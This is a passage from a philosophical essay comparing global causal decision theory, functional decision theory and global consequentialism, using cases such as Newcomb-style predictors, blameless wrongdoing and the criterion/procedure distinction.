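|---|---|---|
| Parfit; Kagan | Best or not best | Other things of the same kind |
| Pettit and Smith | Right or not right | Other things of the same kind |
| Feldman | Obligatory or not obligatory | Nothing directly, since whole worlds compete |

This difference affects the advice people get. In Ord's example, Brian can go to the pub, which is worth 6, or stay at home, which is worth 10 if he works and 2 if he slumps in front of the television. If he stayed at home, he would slump. On Feldman's theory he ought to stay at home, because he stays there and works in the best world open to him. So Feldman is a possibilist, and on his theory Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the book review. The other three accounts are compatible with both possibilism and actualism, on which Brian should go to the pub.

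Comparisons between things of the same kind can also go wrong. Ord imagines comparing the Holocaust with scratching his finger, which he doesn't in fact do. The Holocaust did happen, so supposing it did leaves history as it is. Supposing he scratched his finger adds a scratch, which makes history slightly worse. The scratch therefore ranks below the Holocaust. This ranking is a mistake because both events could happen, so Ord compares two things only if each would exclude the other. For the same reason, we have to compare Nora's whole set of dispositions with other sets, since she could be disposed both to one-box and to be punctual.

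We also have to say what Ord calls the *role* in which we are grading something. A set of rules has different results depending on whether people obey it, teach it or make fun of it. Likewise, "the best disposition for Nora" might mean the best one to have had since last night or the best one to acquire this morning, after the predictor has left.

### Global causal decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes *global expected utility theory*. On this theory, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to dispositions, decision procedures and anything else we can evaluate. If we calculate expected utility causally, this gives global CDT, which he thinks can do everything that FDT's defenders want without FDT's problems.

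His example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose the other player is a good judge of character and will cooperate with 90% probability if Nora is the cooperating type and 10% if she isn't. Being the cooperating type then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and being the defecting type has one of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. When she chooses, however, defecting will bring her $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so defecting is the right act.

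According to MacAskill, whether it is right for an agent to be a cooperator depends on whether other people can tell what she is like, whether she will play again, and whether her past choices affect whom she gets to play with. If the other player knows nothing about her and cooperates 30% of the time, being a cooperator is worth $300,000 and being a defector is worth $301,000.

Some people describe cases like this as "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks this is inaccurate, since nothing is both rational and irrational. The act is irrational, but it comes from a rational disposition.

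### Criterion and procedure

Global CDT also lets us grade the method Nora uses to decide. Moral philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method a person uses to choose. MacAskill compares this to chess. The criterion for winning is checkmate, but players need rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian needn't think about total happiness whenever she chooses, and some people might do less good if they learned that utilitarianism was true. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who said that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress for the sake of the common good.

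The right procedure may lead to a wrong act. Suppose calculating the expected utility of each product would save Nora $2 on a typical purchase but take time worth $5 to her. Buying what she bought last time is then the right procedure, even if another brand would have been the right purchase.

MacAskill uses this distinction against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say FDT gets agents more utility. He finds that they mean several things by this. Sometimes they compare how well people who follow different theories do, and sometimes the average result if one person faced the same problem many times. Elsewhere they refer to expected utility without saying when to calculate it, or to results in worlds the agent knows she isn't in. He thinks they are usually asking which theory would bring a person the most utility over her life if she ran it, which is a question about procedures.

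He adds that FDT wouldn't be the best procedure anyway. The best procedure depends on the world, since nobody should want their child to follow FDT if people burn its followers at the stake. Nobody could do the calculations for any of the three theories all day, so the best procedure for a human would consist mostly of rough rules.

I think the charge succeeds against some of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments but not against their formula. The formula is a criterion because it grades one output of a function, given one observation. One can defend it without claiming that people should calculate with it when making everyday choices. But then the wealth of people who run FDT supports the criterion only if we also accept something like Greene's premise about acts and theories.

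### Blameless wrongdoing

Parfit accepted that the best motives sometimes lead to wrong acts. In his example, Clare loves her child and gives him a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Suppose the benefit to her child is worth 5 and the benefit to the stranger would have been worth 20. Her act is wrong because it does 15 less good than the alternative. Suppose also that her love does 100 more good over her lifetime than impartial motives would, even after we subtract what is lost on occasions like this. Then it would also be wrong for her to make herself stop loving her child, so Parfit calls her act *blameless wrongdoing*.

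According to global CDT, Nora does something similar if she pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. Her disposition to pay saved her life, but the act of paying costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing.

If nobody could have Clare's love and still help the stranger, it seems unfair to require both. Streumer (2003), in *Can Consequentialism Cover Everything?*, argues that consequentialism can cover only things that belong to a combination that agents can bring about. He also argued that a version he calls semi-global consequentialism is false because it implies that blameless wrongdoing is possible. For Nora, the argument can run like this:

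1. Nora ought to be disposed to pay.
2. Nora ought to keep the money.
3. If she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both.
4. So she ought to be disposed to pay *and* keep the money.
5. She can do whatever she ought to do.
6. But she can't be disposed to pay and keep the money.

Step 3 is the principle of *agglomeration*. Brown (2005), in *Blameless Wrongdoing and Agglomeration*, points out that Streumer's argument relies on this principle without mentioning it, and that a semi-global consequentialist can reject it. Streumer (2005), in *Semi-global Consequentialism and Blameless Wrongdoing*, concedes the first point but denies that rejecting the principle is enough to save the view.

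A similar principle for permissions is clearly false. Portmore, in *Foundational Consequentialism and Its Primary Evaluative Focal Point*, describes two electric rails. You may touch the left one and you may touch the right one, since each is harmless alone, but touching both would kill you. This doesn't show that obligations also fail to combine. You can respect both permissions by touching neither rail, but if Nora can't both be disposed to pay and keep the money, she breaks one of her two obligations whatever she does. Rejecting step 3 removes her obligation to do the impossible, but she still can't meet all her obligations, so Streumer seems right that rejecting agglomeration isn't enough.

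Theorists who grade only acts can have the same problem, as Professor Procrastinate's conflicting obligations show. To avoid it, Portmore evaluates acts together with background attitudes.

### What is possible, and when

Perhaps we could avoid the conflict by grading combinations of acts and dispositions. Pettit now describes the theory that he and Smith defended as supporting the best feasible combination of acts, rules, motives and beliefs. Suppose that the driver in the desert always detects Nora's disposition correctly:

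| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Disposed to pay, and pays | Loses $1,000 |
| Disposed to pay, but keeps the money | Loses nothing |
| Disposed to keep the money, and keeps it | Loses $1,000,000 |

The middle combination is the best if it is feasible. It might be, because people sometimes act against their dispositions, and Nora would meet both requirements if she lapsed in this way. But she couldn't plan to lapse, since someone who plans to keep the money isn't disposed to pay. If the middle combination isn't feasible, the best one is to be disposed to pay and to pay. Paying is then right, as it is on Gauthier's theory. We don't require anything impossible of her in either case.

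Feldman's theory avoids the conflict for a similar reason, because everything a person ought to see to is true in each of the best worlds open to her. But which worlds are open changes with time. Ord illustrates this with a doctor who can treat a patient with two doses of drug A, a week apart, or with two doses of drug B, which is slightly worse. Mixing the drugs would be fatal. At the start, the doctor ought to give A today and A next week. If she gives B today, she ought to give B next week. Nobody would object to this change, but Nora's obligations change in the same way once she is safe, because in the best world still open to her she keeps the money. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to assess the combination from a point before the rescue and explain why that point still matters.

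Gitlesen (2016), in *Doing the Best We Can't*, develops a different reply, taken from Elinor Mason. If "ought" implies "can", it isn't true that someone ought to have the best motives and do the best act when she can't do both. So if Clare's love made it impossible for her to help the stranger, she did nothing wrong.

Parfit objected that if all our acts result inevitably from our motives, then on this view nobody can ever do anything except what she does, and no act is ever wrong. He therefore said that Clare could have helped the stranger in the sense that matters, since only her own motives prevented it. But then she ought to have helped, and the conflict returns. Gitlesen answers that Parfit's objection would also count against other moral theories. He suggests keeping the kind of rightness that depends on what an agent knows or believes and giving up the kind that depends on all the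 facts, though he admits that he has no entirely satisfying solution. He also accepts that if psychopaths can't be moved by moral considerations, they never do anything wrong. That is a serious drawback, and in decision theory it would mean that someone unable to resist an extra $1,000 could never be irrational to take it, even if taking it ruined her.

Despite these problems, global CDT still implies that Nora should keep the money when she is at the cash machine. She can't change what sort of person she was in the desert, so the grade of her disposition doesn't affect what she should do now. She might pay anyway if she used the right procedure, which may be to keep her word without calculating. She would then do the wrong act without noticing. If she does stop to ask which act is right, global CDT gives the same answer as CDT alone.

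### Is anything gained by grading dispositions?

If global CDT gives Nora the same advice as CDT whenever she has to act, a critic may wonder what its other grades are for. Global consequentialists say that such grades answer questions that an act-consequentialist can't, such as what kind of person to be. They say that the grades also explain our mixed feelings about cases like Sarah's. Sarah is a doctor who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. If this does the most good, an act-consequentialist has to call it right, but most of us feel that something about Sarah is wrong. A global consequentialist can say that her act is right but her motives are wrong.

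Thornley thinks that an act-consequentialist can say nearly as much. She can't always say that Sarah ought to *develop* compassionate motives instead of ruthless ones, because this takes time. Starting today might stop Sarah from saving the five, and might not make her any kinder for months. But the act-consequentialist can say that the killing is evidence of wrong acts at other times. Suppose that one person in a hundred is extraordinarily ruthless, that half of such people would kill the donor, and that one in a thousand of the rest would. Learning that Sarah did it should raise our confidence that she is extraordinarily ruthless from 1% to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. Ruthless people generally become that way by acting ruthlessly in ordinary situations, where it does harm, and they usually go on doing so. Sarah has therefore probably acted wrongly at other times, which explains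 our unease without grading her motives.

This explanation would fail if motives had no connection with acts in ordinary situations. But the global consequentialist's explanation would then fail too, because compassion would be no better than ruthlessness unless it did some good in another way, such as by making Sarah happier. And if compassion did make her happier, she would usually have acted wrongly in the past by not developing it.

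In Thornley's last case, Sarah exists for only a moment. Her single act is right, but she would have enjoyed that moment more if she had been compassionate. Here the theories do differ, because only global consequentialists call her motives wrong. Thornley thinks this counts against global consequentialism, since Sarah's motives are unfortunate but she didn't choose them and had no time to change them.

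Most of this carries over to Nora, except that Thornley can say compassionate people are more likely to act rightly. By CDT's standard, a one-boxing disposition makes Nora *less* likely to act rightly, since it leads her to leave $1,000 behind. The disposition is valuable because of how the predictor reacts to it, so its value is like the happiness that compassion brings. A causal decision theorist can still say that Nora should have developed the disposition if she had warning. If she had none, she is in the same position as the momentary Sarah. On global CDT her disposition to take both boxes is wrong, whereas Joyce would only say that she was unlucky to have it.

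### Fortunate or fitting

Chappell (2009), in *Reasons Deflate Global Consequentialism*, raises a more basic objection. We have reasons to do things and reasons to want things, but nobody can reason her way directly into having a character trait. She can only come to want it, or act so as to acquire it. So when Pettit and Smith call a certain character "right", they can only mean that it is the most desirable one available, which any act-consequentialist can already accept.

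Ord answered in the comments on a second post, *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009). He thinks that a theory of value ranks only states of the world, so we need a further principle to rank motives. Someone could, for example, rank them by how likely Hamlet would be to have them. Ord also finds nothing odd in reasons to be compassionate or cheerful. Chappell thinks that these are really reasons to act or to want something. He compares being compassionate or cheerful to bleeding, which might sometimes do good but which nobody does for a reason.

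We can also ask whether a procedure would be rational, or *fitting*, to use. Chappell thinks this is a real question but that global consequentialists answer it wrongly, because the procedure with the best results isn't always the most rational one. Beliefs are the clearest case. For example, a patient's unfounded belief that she will recover may help her recover, but that doesn't make it reasonable. Pettit concedes that even the best beliefs to hold must respond to evidence. In a paper on this kind of objection, Chappell considers a caricatured utilitarian who would commit atrocities in the name of efficiency without hesitation or regret. Her attitudes seem perverse, which is a different complaint from their having bad results. *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* recommends keeping consequentialism as a theory of how to act and giving other kinds of answers to other questions. Chappell (2024),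 in *Consequentialism*, likewise disputes the idea that only one normative question arises about a person's character.

The same ambiguity affects MacAskill's proposal. He defines the right disposition as the one with the highest expected utility, then calls it the rational disposition. But if CDT is true, someone disposed to take both boxes is disposed to respond correctly to her reasons, so hers is the rational disposition in Chappell's sense, even though it leaves her with less money. Rachel admits only that it would have been *better* to be the refusing type. I think her wording is safer, because it doesn't imply that she reasons badly.

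### What Gauthier and FDT's defenders would miss

Gauthier would reject the separate standard for acts that this argument relies on. He would also say that global CDT leaves Ada no better able to give Ben a sincere assurance, because to do so she would have to stop believing in the theory or become someone who knowingly acts irrationally. A global theorist can accept this, since a criterion may be true but bad to believe, and Parfit said much the same about the self-interest theory. But Gauthier wanted an account of rationality that people could accept openly while still trusting one another.

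Yudkowsky and Soares would have a different complaint. MacAskill offers global CDT as a way to keep what is attractive about FDT, but it often gives different verdicts even on dispositions:

| Situation | Global CDT: right disposition | Global CDT: right act | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor will examine Nora tomorrow | One-boxing | Take both | Take B alone |
| He modelled her before she was born | Two-boxing | Take both | Take B alone |
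| Twins who came to reason alike independently | Defecting | Defect | Cooperate |

The theories give different verdicts on dispositions in the lower two rows because Nora's disposition doesn't cause the forecast or her twin's choice. MacAskill could add the outputs of Nora's function to the things he evaluates. But to get FDT's verdicts, he would also have to count things that depend on those outputs but aren't caused by them. He also doubts that there is any fact about which physical processes compute her function.
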